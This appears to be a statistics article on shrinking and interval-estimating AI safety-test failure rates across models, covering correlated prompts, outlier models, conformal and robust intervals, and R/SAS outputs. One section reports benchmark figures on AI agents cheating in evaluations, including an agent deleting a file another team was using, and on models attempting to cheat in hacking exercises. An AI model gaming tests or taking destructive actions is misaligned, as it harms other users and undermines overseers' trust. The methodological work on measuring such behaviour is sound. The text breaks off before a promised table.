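The popular R packages lme4 and glmmTMB report only the first part and the first two parts, respectively. Ning and colleagues note that the third becomes negligible when there are many groups with many observations each, but ten models is a small number of groups. According to RDocumentation, the R function get_cPredVar includes a bootstrap correction similar to Booth and Hobert's.

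Ning and colleagues tested both packages on simulated data with 25 to 200 groups and 25 to 200 observations per group. The nominal 95% intervals had coverage of 93% to 96% in glmmTMB and 41% to 92% in lme4. Coverage in lme4 got worse with more observations per group. With 25 groups, it fell for the random intercept from 82% with 25 observations per group to 52% with 200. The extra observations reduced the first part of the variance but barely changed the error from the estimated mean, which lme4 omits.

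The shortfall should be somewhat smaller for a failure rate. Those intervals are for u_i, a group's distance from the mean, and any error in the mean carries over to that distance. For the rate itself, μ + u_i, most of that error cancels when the group has plenty of data. However, the simulation used a Poisson model, in which counts have no upper limit, and gave the software the true variance of the random effects. It therefore leaves out the error in A, which caused most of the problem in the original ten-model example.

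Bootstrap calibration can reduce the coverage error further. *New Important Developments in Small Area Estimation* (2013) describes a calibrated interval with an error of order 1/m², compared with 1/m for the plug-in version. But that interval uses only the estimated parameters, not the group's own results, so a developer whose model had no failures would be unlikely to accept it.

### Prompts that fail together

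All of these binomial methods assume that the prompts are independent. Evaluators often write several prompts from one template, and a model that falls for one version tends to fall for the rest. With V prompts per template, the true sampling variance is larger than the binomial one by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

1 + (V − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between results from the same template.

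The original ten models have a mean failure rate of 10%. If their 200 prompts came from 40 templates with five versions each, ρ is 0.2, and each model has its own weak templates, then the design effect is 1.8 and D is 8.1 instead of 4.5. The total variance is still 11.94, which leaves only 3.84 for A, so model 10's estimate should be 11.8%, not 13.4%. An evaluator who assumes independence would calculate a mean squared error of 2.80 for her estimate, but the actual mean squared error, w²D + (1 − w)²A with her weight of 0.623, is 3.7. If ρ were 0.5, D would be 13.5, and noise alone could explain all the differences among the models.

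(If the models all fail on the same templates, much of the extra noise is common to them. It then affects the pooled mean more than the differences, and this calculation overstates the loss of A.)

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect on capability benchmarks. For one small model's answers to grade-school math problems, ρ was 0.74. The standard deviation of scores on 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. The usual interval was about as wide in both cases, so its coverage fell to about half with ten templates. Programming tasks from the same code repository were much less alike, with a typical ρ of about 0.04.

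Resampling whole templates raised coverage to 85% for the ten-template tests. Qiu got better coverage, 93% to 98% on the concentrated tests, by estimating ρ from separate pilot data and widening the usual interval by the square root of the design effect. With this method, coverage fell to 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Some safety suites use a similar rule, counting a prompt as a failure if any of several attacks succeeds, so the correction may be too small for them as well.

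Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped questions. The normal interval's coverage was too low in small samples, even with a standard error adjusted for the groups. Only a Bayesian model that drew each group's rate from a beta distribution had the right coverage at every sample size.

Often nobody has recorded which prompts belong together. Llewellyn and colleagues group prompts by meaning, converting each one to a list of numbers and putting prompts with similar lists together. They tested this on four sets of attacks from Garak, a tool that probes language models for security weaknesses, using two models with 2.8 billion parameters. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent tests by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

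Their corrected intervals are still often narrower than the naive ones. On one attack set, the naive estimate for the model Mamba-2.8B was 31% (interval 22% to 40%), and the corrected estimate was 26% (24% to 28%). Using groups labeled by people, the estimate was 20%. The corrected interval is probably narrower because the method averages over the groups in this set as if they were the complete list, and runs each prompt 25 times. The interval then reflects the noise between runs but not the choice of groups. An evaluator who wants a rate for new kinds of attack therefore can't use this interval's width to calculate D.

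Repeated runs of one prompt are an extreme case of dependence. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) estimates a separate rate for each prompt from repeated runs and finds harmful prompts that models seldom refuse. If a few such prompts account for all the failures, ten runs of each of 200 prompts give 2,000 results but only 200 prompts' worth of information about the suite.

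Dependence between prompts also weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. With a design effect of 3, 200 prompts are equivalent to about 67 independent ones, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 4.5% instead of 1.5%. But a suite with no failures contains no information about ρ, so the evaluator has to estimate it from earlier tests or from models that failed.

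### When no variance can be calculated

An evaluator who doesn't know ρ can still allow for dependence by calculating D from the variation between templates, but this brings back the original problem in small subgroups. The variation can't be measured in a hazard category with only one template, and it is measured as zero in a category where the model never fails.

Wakefield, Jiang and Wu (2026) ran into this problem in *Automatic Variance Adjustment for Small Area Estimation* with a survey of child malnutrition in Zambia. The survey sampled clusters of households, and the condition studied affects about 4.2% of young children nationally. The Fay–Herriot model needs a variance for every district, but of the 115 districts, three had no data and another 24 had no usable variance. Ten of those 24 had only one cluster, and in the other 14 every cluster had the same observed rate.

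Wakefield and colleagues solve this by adding a phantom cluster with the national rate and an average survey weight, then applying the usual variance formula to the enlarged sample. Suppose a hazard category has four templates with five prompts each and no failures, in a suite with an overall failure rate of 10%. Adding a fifth template with a 10% failure rate raises the category's rate to 2%, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The interval, calculated on the log-odds scale as in their method, runs from 0.3% to 13%. Its upper end is close to the 13.9% bound for zero failures in 20 independent tests, so the result is believable.

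The adjustment requires no modeling skill, and Wakefield and colleagues have built it into an R package, surveyPrev. It changed some substantive conclusions in the Zambian data. For a category with no failures, though, the evaluator must use the adjusted rate of 2% as well as the adjusted variance, because a rate of zero has no log-odds. Applying the Fay–Herriot model then pulls the category toward the overall rate a second time.

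## Models that do not resemble the rest

The main safety objection to shrinkage is that it makes an unusually dangerous model look more ordinary. The corrections for estimated variances don't answer this objection, because the problem remains even when the evaluator knows every variance exactly.

If we treat the pooled mean of 10% and the between-group variance of 7.44 as known, the true rates have a standard deviation of 2.73 points. A model three standard deviations above the mean has a true failure rate of 18.2%, which is also what its direct estimates would average over repeated tests. With a shrinkage factor of 0.377, shrinkage lowers the estimate by an average of 0.377 × 8.2 = 3.1 points, to 15.1%. The model's shrunken rate would fall below the company's 15% limit in 47% of evaluations, compared with 7% for its direct estimate.

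The interval's half-width is 3.28 points, barely more than the average pull of 3.08, so the interval includes 18.2% only when the shrunken estimate falls no more than 0.2 points below its average of 15.1%. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.623 × 2.12 = 1.32 points, so this happens only 56% of the time. In practically all of the misses, the interval is too low.

| True rate | Standard deviations above the mean | Average pull, in points | Coverage |
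|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0% | 0 | 0 | 98.7% |
| 12.7% | 1 | 1.0 | 95.5% |
| 15.5% | 2 | 2.1 | 82.3% |
| 18.2% | 3 | 3.1 | 56.0% |
| 20.9% | 4 | 4.1 | 26.5% |

Average coverage is still exactly 95% if the true rates are normally distributed, because most models are close to the mean and only one in 740 is three or more standard deviations above it. *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage* (Yu and Hoff, 2016) describes the same pattern for shrunken intervals in general, with coverage too high for groups near the average and too low for groups far from it. Widening the interval to the Prasad–Rao half-width of 3.75 points would raise coverage for the 18.2% model only to about 69%.

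The usual reply, as in the earlier argument for shrinking, is that the evaluator sees only observed rates, and most models observed at 18.2% have lower true rates and failed more often in the test by chance. But this depends on the normal curve accurately describing how rare very dangerous models are, and ten models are too few to check that.

A very extreme model is partly protected from shrinkage when the evaluator has to estimate A, because it raises the estimate. If Model 10 had failed 60 of its 200 prompts, the estimated A would be 46 and the shrinkage factor only 0.09, so its rate would move from 30% to 28.4%. The other nine models would lose most of the benefit of pooling, since their shrinkage factor would be 0.49 without Model 10. In a pool of a hundred models, one outlier would have much less effect on A, and its own rate would shrink more.

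### The spread of real cheating rates

In Gray Swan's December 2026 figures for 20 models, agents cheated in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 25 scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

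The tracker's front page and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) together give rates for eight of the models:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
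| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These eight models have a mean cheating rate of 18.8% and a standard deviation of 24.4 points. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would give 22% of models a negative cheating rate. The eight aren't a random sample, since news reports tend to name the best and worst models, but no plausible rates for the other twelve would make the population look normally distributed.

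Noise can't explain much of this spread. Even with only 125 independent runs per model, the standard error would be at most 4.5 points, so the shrinkage factor would be about 0.03 and shrinkage would hardly change the worst models' rates. The harm is to the estimates for models with low rates. At least six of the 20 models have rates of 4.1% or less, and an evaluator could usefully pool them with each other, but using a single A large enough to include Gemini 3.8 Flash prevents this.

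Converting the eight rates to log-odds spreads them fairly evenly and puts Gemini 3.8 Flash only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The spread also depends on the test. In Gray Swan's November 2026 red-teaming contest, the share of attempts that broke a model's safeguards ranged only from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models. An evaluator therefore has to decide for each test whether the AI models are similar enough to pool.

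### Families, versions and new releases

A change of scale doesn't fix the grouping by developer. The seven lowest cheating rates in the tracker all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic. If someone told the evaluator that the next model came from one of those two companies, she would expect a lower rate than if it came from SpaceX. The models are therefore not exchangeable, and the two-level model assumes that they are. (The same condition caused trouble for suites.)

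AISI's hacking exercise is a smaller example and easier to work through. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%) and GPT-5.5 in 54 (11.4%). Claude Opus 4.7 tried in 9.1% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The five rates have a mean of 11.0% and a variance of 6.5. With 475 independent runs per model, the sampling variance is about 2.1, which leaves 4.5 for A. Shrinking toward the common mean moves GPT-5.4 from 14.1% to 13.1% and Mythos Preview from 7.8% to 8.8%.

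The average GPT rate is 12.7% and the average Claude rate is 8.5%, and the rates vary around those averages less than noise alone would produce. All of the estimated between-model variance, A, comes from the difference between the developers. Shrinkage toward the common mean therefore moves the Claude models toward the GPT models for no good reason, and the distance depends on how many models each company has in the test. With six GPT models and the same GPT average, the common mean would have been 11.6%, and both Claude estimates would have been higher. A developer could therefore raise its rivals' estimated rates by entering several versions of a model with a high failure rate.

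The evaluator can add a developer effect, either as a covariate or as another random effect:

y_i = μ + f_d + u_i + e_i

Here f_d is the deviation of developer d's models from the overall mean. Each model's estimate then shrinks toward an estimate for its own developer. This is only a partial remedy. With two or three developers, the variance of f_d is even harder to estimate than A was with ten models. If a developer has only one model in the test, its f_d and u_i can't be separated, so that model's estimate still shrinks toward everyone else's average. This would happen to the first model from a new company that has done little safety training.

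Models from the same developer don't all resemble each other either. Google's three models in the table have cheating rates of 8.0%, 18.6% and 62.8%. Shrinking Gemini 4 Neon's rate toward Google's average would make the model look much worse than it is.

If a change in training has made a new version of a model less safe, shrinking its estimated failure rate toward the previous version's rate hides part of the increase. Successive versions usually have much in common, which is a reason to shrink this way, but developers often test a new version to find out whether such an increase has occurred. A new release can also differ from the whole pool in ways the evaluator knows in advance, such as greater capability or a new training method. The evaluator can include these as covariates, but a pool of ten models can support only one or two.

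Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2021), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, recommend using covariates when coverage may differ systematically between known kinds of groups. Their method then controls average coverage within each kind, given enough data. It doesn't guarantee coverage for a model that is dangerous for a reason nobody recorded. Coverage is poor for models whose true failure rates are far from what their covariates predict, and the evaluator can't identify those models from the data.

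### Intervals for the worst population

Armstrong and colleagues keep the usual shrunken estimate but drop the assumption that true rates are normally distributed. They choose the interval's width so that average coverage is at least 95% for any population with the given variance. The interval that Fogliato and colleagues used in their trial on language models was of this type. Its width comes from five steps:

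1. Express the pull of shrinkage in standard errors. A model u points from the mean has an average pull of Bu, and its shrunken estimate has a standard error of (1 − B)√D. The ratio is b = u√D/A, which is 2.33 for the model with a true rate of 18.2%.
2. Calculate how often an interval of ± χ standard errors misses the true rate for a given b. This is Φ(−χ − b) + Φ(−χ + b), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x.
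3. Average b² over the population. The average of u² is A, so the average of b² is D/A whatever the shape of the population. For the ten models it is 0.60.
4. Find the population with that average b² and the highest average miss rate. A graph of the miss rate against b² starts almost flat, rises steeply and then levels off near 1. The highest average lies on a straight line from the start of the curve to the point where the line just touches it. The worst population therefore has most models exactly at the mean and a few at the touching point. (If D/A is beyond that point, every model in the worst population is equally far from the mean.)
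5. Increase χ until the highest average miss rate is 5%.

For the ten models, χ is 2.66, compared with 2.48 for the normal-model interval in the same units. The half-width increases by only 7%, from 3.28 to 3.52 points, because even the worst population would have reduced the normal interval's average coverage only to 93.9%. With only 20 prompts per model, the worst-case coverage is about 87%, and it falls to 74% as the share of the observed deviation kept after shrinkage approaches zero. Armstrong and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the loss is under five points if that share is at least 0.3, and for the ten models it is 0.62.

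This guarantee applies to the average across models, so coverage can be much lower for models that differ from the rest. In the worst population for the ten models, about 92% of models have a true failure rate of exactly 10%, and the other 8% have rates 9.9 percentage points away. The robust interval covers the first group 99% of the time and the second group 44% of the time, which averages to 95%. If the models in the second group all fail about 20% of the time, the interval misses most of the models that a safety evaluator most needs to find.

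Armstrong and colleagues defend average coverage partly because it is consistent with the choice to shrink. Anyone who shrinks has already accepted worse estimates for a few unusual groups in exchange for better ones overall, and the intervals have low coverage for nearly the same groups. In the ten-model example, the robust interval's coverage drops below 95% for models more than 3.6 points from the mean, and the shrunken estimate becomes less accurate than the direct one beyond 4.4 points. Their argument suits a study of a few hundred neighborhoods or schools, where an error about one place does roughly as much harm as an error about another. In safety testing, the harm from underestimating one very dangerous model can exceed the benefit of slightly better estimates for all the ordinary ones, which is a reason to doubt the shrunken estimate as well as its interval.

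The method also needs many groups, because it estimates the variance from the data and its guarantee holds only as the number of groups grows. A version that also uses the estimated kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, gives shorter intervals when the population is normal, but kurtosis is almost impossible to estimate from ten models. The paper's simulations use 100 to 500 groups. With normally distributed noise, the average coverage of the robust intervals stayed above 91% in all 24 designs, while that of the normal-model intervals fell as low as 79%.

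### Estimating the shape of the population

The robust interval allows for populations that the data may already rule out. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Xie, 2026) estimates the whole distribution of true effects and uses it in place of the normal curve. Each group's interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of its possible true values, given its observed result. If the population consisted of many safe models and a separate cluster of dangerous ones, the estimate for a model observed in the dangerous cluster would move toward the other dangerous models instead of toward an overall average that describes no actual model.

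As the number of groups grows, this interval's coverage approaches exactly 95% among groups with the same observed result. The robust interval guarantees only an average coverage of at least 95% across results. Because the new guarantee is conditional on the observed rate rather than the true one, coverage can still be poor for a model with a high true failure rate that happened to do well on the test.

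The method converges extremely slowly. The distribution of observed rates is the distribution of true rates blurred by sampling noise, and the method has to remove the blur. Normally distributed noise almost erases the fine detail, so any attempt to recover it also magnifies chance irregularities in the data. Xie proves that the coverage error falls only logarithmically with the number of groups, and that no other method of this kind can do better in general. If the error were proportional to 1/log m, where m is the number of models, halving it would take 100 models instead of 10, and halving it again would take 10,000.

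Even so, in Xie's simulations the intervals stayed close to nominal coverage when the true distribution wasn't normal, and they were much shorter than the direct intervals. The normal-model interval was usually shorter still but often fell below nominal coverage, while the robust interval often exceeded it. An evaluator with several hundred groups, such as one for each combination of model and hazard category, could try the method. With only ten models, the estimated shape of the distribution would depend mostly on two or three unusual ones.

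### Conformal intervals

Conformal methods set an interval's width from the prediction errors for other groups, without assuming a particular distribution of true values. Zhang and Tuoto (2026), in *Conformal confidence intervals with an application to small area estimation*, adapt them to shrunken estimates. They fit a regression to a random half of the groups. For each remaining group, they center the interval halfway between the direct estimate and the regression's prediction. They set the half-width to half of one of the largest distances between observed and predicted values among the other remaining groups.

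The method works because the interval's center is exactly halfway between the direct estimate and the prediction. Let the direct estimate be θ + e, where θ is the true value and e is noise, and let the prediction be p. The distance from the true value to the center is then half of |θ − p − e|, and half the observed prediction error is half of |θ − p + e|. If noise of any given size is equally likely to be positive or negative, these two distances have the same distribution. The evaluator can therefore learn from observed prediction errors how far the center tends to be from the true value, even though she never sees that value. She doesn't need the sampling variance, which would avoid the problem of prompts that fail together.

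With n groups to set the width, the method can guarantee at most n/(n + 1) coverage, so 95% coverage requires at least 19 such groups, plus the group in question and the ones used to fit the regression. With the default split, that comes to 40 models. Ten models would leave four to set the width, which would limit the guarantee to 80%.

Zhang and Tuoto tested the conformal method on the share of commuters in 164 Tuscan municipalities, using simulated surveys based on real data. Its average coverage matched the nominal 95.1% in all five simulated populations. The EBLUP interval's coverage ranged from 86% to 99% with a good estimate of the sampling variance, but fell to between 65% and 69% with the binomial formula p(1 − p)/n, which ignored the survey's design. The conformal half-widths ranged from 2.3 to 4.6 points, depending on how well commuting in 2011 predicted the simulated rates, compared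 with 3.6 for the direct interval. With a common mean in place of that covariate, the conformal half-widths rose to between 8.2 and 9.5 points. The direct interval is therefore the better choice for an evaluator without a strong covariate.

The guarantee again holds only on average, and Zhang and Tuoto show that it can fail to protect an outlier. Suppose three groups have observed values of 1, 2 and 1,000, and the same true and predicted value. The widths for the first two groups include the third group's huge error, so their intervals contain the true value. The third group's width comes from the other two, so its interval always misses the true value, even though overall coverage is the guaranteed two-thirds.

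### Equal coverage for every model

Yu and Hoff meet a stricter target with an interval that uses information from the other groups but has 95% coverage for every group, whatever that group's true value. Their interval builds on a method that John Pratt published in 1963.

A 95% confidence interval is the set of true rates that a test with a 5% error rate wouldn't reject. The usual test rejects a proposed rate if the observed rate is in the highest 2.5% or the lowest 2.5% of results that the proposed rate would produce. But the 5% can be split unequally. For example, a test that rejects the lowest 4% and the highest 1% still wrongly rejects a true rate 5% of the time. Coverage stays at 95% for every true rate even if the split differs from one proposed rate to another, because each test still has a 5% error rate.

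The pooled mean and A determine the best split. If a proposed rate far above the mean is wrong, the real rate is probably lower, so the test should use nearly all of its 5% to reject low results. For a proposed rate exactly at the mean, the equal split is best. Yu and Hoff give the formula for the split that minimizes the expected width when the true values come from a normal population. If the population isn't normal, the intervals may be wider than necessary, but their coverage doesn't change.

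With the mean and A still taken as known, the results for three observed rates are:

| Observed rate | Direct | Shrunken | Yu and Hoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0% | 5.8% to 14.2% | 6.7% to 13.3% | 6.5% to 13.5% |
| 15.5% (Model 10) | 11.3% to 19.7% | 10.1% to 16.7% | 10.8% to 19.0% |
| 18.2% | 14.0% to 22.3% | 11.8% to 18.4% | 12.1% to 21.7% |

The shrinkage interval is 16% shorter than the direct interval for a model whose observed failure rate equals the mean, about the same length for Model 10, and 15% longer for a model observed at 18.2%. For the unusual models, the extra length is on the side toward the mean and the upper end is only 0.7 points lower, so a company that looks at the upper end would hardly be misled about a dangerous model.

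The coverage is exact only if the split for a model does not depend on that model's own results. In practice the evaluator would estimate the mean and A for Model 10 from the other nine models, which gives a mean of 9.4% and an A of 4.7. The interval becomes 10.2% to 19.0%, slightly wider than the direct interval.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that, by another of Pratt's results, a 95% interval with guaranteed coverage for each group can be at most 15% shorter, in expectation, than the direct interval, even if the analyst happens to tune it to the right answer. Any larger reduction in length from shrinkage comes from letting coverage fall below 95% for some groups. An evaluator who must be able to defend each model's interval separately therefore has little to gain from pooling.

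### Reporting only the worst model

Coverage can change again if the evaluator publishes an interval only for the model with the highest failure rate. In a normal population with known variances, the shrunken interval isn't affected, because it has 95% coverage at every observed rate. Otherwise, coverage depends on whether one model differs from the rest. The last two columns below give the coverage of the published interval in two cases: all ten models have a true rate of 10%, or nine do and the tenth has a true rate of 18.2%. All the intervals use the original mean and A.

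| Interval | Any one 10% model | Any one 18.2% model | Worst of ten, all alike | Worst of ten, one at 18.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 95% | 95% | 78% | 95% |
| Shrunken, normal model | 99% | 56% | 94% | 57% |
| Robust | 99% | 63% | 96% | 64% |
| Yu and Hoff | 95% | 95% | 78% | 95% |

The direct interval's coverage is 78% because of the selection effect calculated earlier for ten identical models. The shrunken interval fails when one model stands out, because that model almost always has the worst result. Its average coverage over all ten models is still 94% in that case, so an evaluator who checked only the average would find nothing wrong. Equal coverage for every model does not correct for selection either, because it applies to a model chosen in advance.

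A simple solution is to widen the ten direct intervals until there is a 95% chance that every one contains its model's true rate. The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.80, and Model 10's interval becomes 9.6% to 21.4%. The evaluator can then publish any of the ten intervals, for any reason, and the guarantee still holds. Armstrong and colleagues note that shrinkage can't substantially shorten intervals with this guarantee. They also offer a version of the robust interval for groups whose observed values fall in a chosen range, but it requires an estimate of the density of observed rates, and ten models are too few for that.

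Hoff and Tokdar (2025), in *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups*, distinguish two kinds of coverage that an evaluator might promise for the worst model's interval. Marginal coverage is how often the interval is right, averaged over whichever model turns out to be the worst. Selective coverage must be 95% for each model, counting only the cases where that model turns out to be the worst. In their example, a county uses test scores to find an underperforming school. The superintendent may care only about marginal coverage, but the staff of the chosen school care about how often the interval is right when their school is chosen. A regulator would be in the superintendent's position, and the developer of Model 10 would be in the staff's. The widened direct intervals have at least 95% marginal coverage, but they don't guarantee selective coverage.

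Exact selective coverage is impractical. Hoff and Tokdar prove that any interval with this property must also have 95% coverage given the results of all the other groups, and that its expected width is then infinite. The problem is visible in an existing method by Andrews and colleagues, which treats Model 10's result as a draw from a normal curve cut off below Model 9's 14.0%, since Model 10 would otherwise not have been the worst. This gives Model 10 an interval of 4.1% to 19.5%. The lower end is so low because a fairly safe model rarely scores above 14.0%, but when it does, it usually scores only slightly above, as Model 10 did. If Model 9 had failed 30 prompts instead of 28, the lower end would have been below zero.

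Hoff and Tokdar instead use the other groups' data to build an interval with finite width and approximately correct selective coverage over a plausible range of true values. In their comparisons, better selective coverage always came with wider intervals. They also consider the case where an analyst reports a new group only if its result is higher than every established group's. An evaluator who announces a new release only when it fails more often than every earlier model does the same. Marginal coverage has no meaning in this case, because only one model could ever have been announced.

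## Reporting shrunken rates

A reader who sees only "13.4% (9.7% to 17.2%)" can't tell how many tests the figure is based on, which models the evaluator pooled or how she calculated the interval. Because the result depends on these choices, the evaluator should choose the target, the pool and the method before testing begins, and report enough detail for someone else to redo the analysis.

### Choosing a method

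Decisions about a specific model should use that model's direct estimate, because a shrinkage interval can miss the true failure rate by a wide margin when the model differs from the others. Shrinkage is more useful for questions about the whole set of models, such as which hazard categories need more testing.

| Case | What to report |
|---|---|
| Decision about one model | Direct rate with a Wilson interval or a one-sided bound |
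| Five groups or fewer | Direct rates only |
| About 6 to 20 groups, similar test counts | Direct rates, with shrunken rates and Prasad–Rao intervals beside them |
| More than 20 groups, similar test counts | Shrunken rates with Prasad–Rao intervals, and the direct rates |
| Very unequal test counts | Hirose's adjusted-likelihood interval or a full Bayesian fit |
| Some groups with fewer than about five failures | Beta-binomial or logistic mixed model, averaged over the variance components |
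| Several random effects, such as models and suites | Full Bayesian fit or parametric bootstrap |
| Rate on a suite not yet run | t interval across suites |
| Hundreds of groups, clearly not normal | Robust interval |

The cutoffs are rough, and one evaluation can fall into several rows. A breakdown by language, for example, often has unequal counts and few failures, and a Bayesian logistic model can handle both.

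Shrinkage is also unnecessary when each model has answered many prompts. If the ten models had each answered more than about 1,100, the shrinkage factor would be below 0.1, and the estimates would barely change. If the evaluator knows in advance that a model is different from the others, such as a research model with no safety training, she should also leave it out of the pool and report its direct rate separately.

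### What to print

NIST argues that evaluations are more valid when evaluators adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. For Model 10, that could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Count | 31 failures in 200 prompts |
| Direct rate | 15.5% (11.3% to 19.7%) |
| Shrunken rate | 13.4% (9.7% to 17.2%) |
| Pooled mean | 10.0% (7.5% to 12.5%), from ten models |
| Standard deviation of true rates | 2.7 points (1.1 to 5.9) |
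| Target | True rate on further prompts like those in this suite |
| Sampling variance | 4.5 for every model, from the pooled rate, with prompts treated as independent |
| Method | REML, Prasad–Rao variance, multiplier of 1.96 |
| Simulated coverage | 95% at the estimated variances |

The counts are the most important entry, because a reader who has them for all ten models can try another method. The standard deviation is poorly known, and its range shows how much the shrunken rate depends on it. Model 10's estimate would be 11.2% at the low end of that range and 14.9% at the high end.

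If the estimated between-group variance is zero, the evaluator should report that the test detected no differences between the models, instead of printing ten identical rates.

### A coverage check

The evaluator can test her interval on artificial data before relying on it:

1. Choose a mean and a between-group variance A, starting with the estimates.
2. Draw a true rate for each model.
3. Draw each model's failures from those rates, using the real number of prompts and any grouping of prompts into templates.
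4. Run the whole analysis on the artificial results, including the estimation of A and the rule for an estimate of zero.
5. Record which intervals contain the true rates drawn in step 2.
6. Repeat 10,000 times, and calculate coverage for each model and for whichever model had the highest observed rate.
7. Repeat everything with a lower A, with a higher A, and with one model's true rate set far above the others.

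With 10,000 repetitions, the simulation error in a coverage of 95% is only about 0.2 points. Step 7 is necessary because the estimate of A may be wrong. For ten models with equal sampling variances and normally distributed rates, a direct calculation gives the coverage that the simulation should roughly reproduce:

| True A | Plug-in interval | Prasad–Rao interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 64% | 97% |
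| 7.44 | 84% | 95% |
| 20 | 93% | 95% |

All three values of A are consistent with the observed rates. An evaluator who checked only A = 20 might conclude the plug-in interval was good enough.

### What common software returns

Most mixed-model software prints a standard error that omits part of the uncertainty. Das and colleagues say practitioners customarily report g1 + g2, which leaves out the error in estimating A.

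In the R package lme4, the function ranef returns each group's estimated random effect. According to lme4's *Extract the modes of the random effects*, the variances it returns with these estimates are conditional on the estimated model parameters, so they correspond to g1. The predict function gives no standard errors by default. Its option se.fit = TRUE, added in 2023, allows for error in the pooled mean but treats the variance components as known. Before version 1.1-38, released in December 2025, this option wrongly gave standard errors in log-odds when a user requested predicted rates from a logistic model. Near a rate of 10%, those standard errors are about 11 times too large.

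The lme4 help page still calls the option experimental and recommends a bootstrap function, bootMer, to account for uncertainty in the variances. According to *Package 'lme4'* (Bates, Maechler and colleagues, 2026), bootMer by default draws new random effects, simulates data and refits the model. But the user's function receives only the refitted model, so the evaluator has to write her own simulation loop to compare the new estimates with the simulated true rates.

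Setting use.u = TRUE fixes the random effects at their estimates, which are already shrunken. In the ten-model example, the variance of these estimates is 4.6, compared with an estimated A of 7.4, so the artificial models would be too similar. In Bates and colleagues' dye-batch example, many bootstrap estimates of the between-batch standard deviation are exactly zero.

The R package glmmTMB also omits standard errors by default, according to its *prediction* page. With se.fit = TRUE, it computes them using a function from TMB, the library it is built on. The formula, given in TMB's *General sdreport function*, includes g2 but only one of the two g3 terms. The formula's allowance for error in A uses each model's own data, so it is larger for models far from the mean.

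By default, PROC MIXED in SAS leaves out the error in estimating A, but the option DDFM=KENWARDROGER corrects for it fully. According to SAS's *The MIXED Procedure*, this option inflates the variances of both fixed and random effects by the method of Prasad and Rao, and of Harville and Jeske. It changes the printed random effects and the data set of predictions as well as the tests. DDFM=SATTERTHWAITE changes only the degrees of freedom.

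For some covariance structures, the Kenward–Roger correction includes a second-order term that can make standard errors smaller. The suboption FIRSTORDER removes this term, and SAS later added KENWARDROGER2 to reduce the bias in those cases. SAS's *The GLIMMIX Procedure* offers the same options for binomial data, although Kenward and Roger derived their method for normal data. If the estimated variance is zero, SAS leaves it out of the degrees-of-freedom adjustment and writes a message to the log, so the evaluator should read the log before quoting the interval.

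The R package *sae* fits the Fay–Herriot model. Its function eblupFH returns the shrunken rates, and mseFH returns their estimated mean squared errors. Both functions take sampling variances, so entering standard errors instead gives the wrong amount of shrinkage. Another R package, *saeMSPE*, by Xiao, Liu and colleagues, restricts each error formula to suitable methods of estimating A. Its Prasad–Rao option accepts only the method of moments, and its Datta–Lahiri option accepts only maximum likelihood or REML.

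The table translates these outputs into the terms of the normal model. The last column applies a multiplier of 1.96 to the ten-model example.

| Software and setting | Variance terms | Half-width, in points |
|---|---|---|
| lme4, ranef | g1 | 3.3 |
| lme4, predict with se.fit = TRUE | g1 + g2 | 3.4 |
| glmmTMB, predict with se.fit = TRUE | g1 + g2 + g3 | 3.6 on average |
| SAS PROC MIXED, default | g1 + g2 | 3.4 |
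| SAS PROC MIXED, DDFM=KENWARDROGER | g1 + g2 + 2g3 | 3.7 |
| *sae*, mseFH with REML | g1 + g2 + 2g3 | 3.7 |

Packages that sample from the full posterior, such as HiBayES, average over A by default. Their users should report the prior instead, because with ten models the prior can change the result more than all the terms in this table.

A package may not account for every source of uncertainty that its documentation lists. *Prediction Intervals from merMod Objects*, the guide to an R package that builds on lme4, lists uncertainty in the variance parameters as something a proper interval must include, but presents the package's faster method as a first approximation to the full bootstrap. The guide also lists the residual variance of single observations, which belongs in an interval for one new result but not in an interval for a true rate.

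### Limits and release decisions

Suppose the company blocks a model only if its whole interval lies above 10%. The plug-in interval for Model 10 runs from 10.1% to 16.7%, so the company blocks the model. The corrected Prasad–Rao interval runs from 9.7% to 17.2%, so the company releases it, even though this interval includes higher failure rates. Under this rule, greater uncertainty makes release more likely, so a developer could benefit from testing its model less.

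(The direct interval, 11.3% to 19.7%, also lies above 10%. If the company had singled out Model 10 before testing, that would be reasonable evidence against it. If it picked the model for having the worst score, the widened interval of 9.6% to 21.4% applies.)

Under a safer rule, the company releases a model only if a one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is below the limit, so uncertainty counts against release. For a normal interval, this bound is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is stricter because it is a 97.5% bound, so the report should specify which one it uses.

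The choice between direct and shrunken rates affects two models at the company's actual limit of 15%. The table uses the Wilson method for the direct bounds and the Prasad–Rao variance for the shrunken ones.

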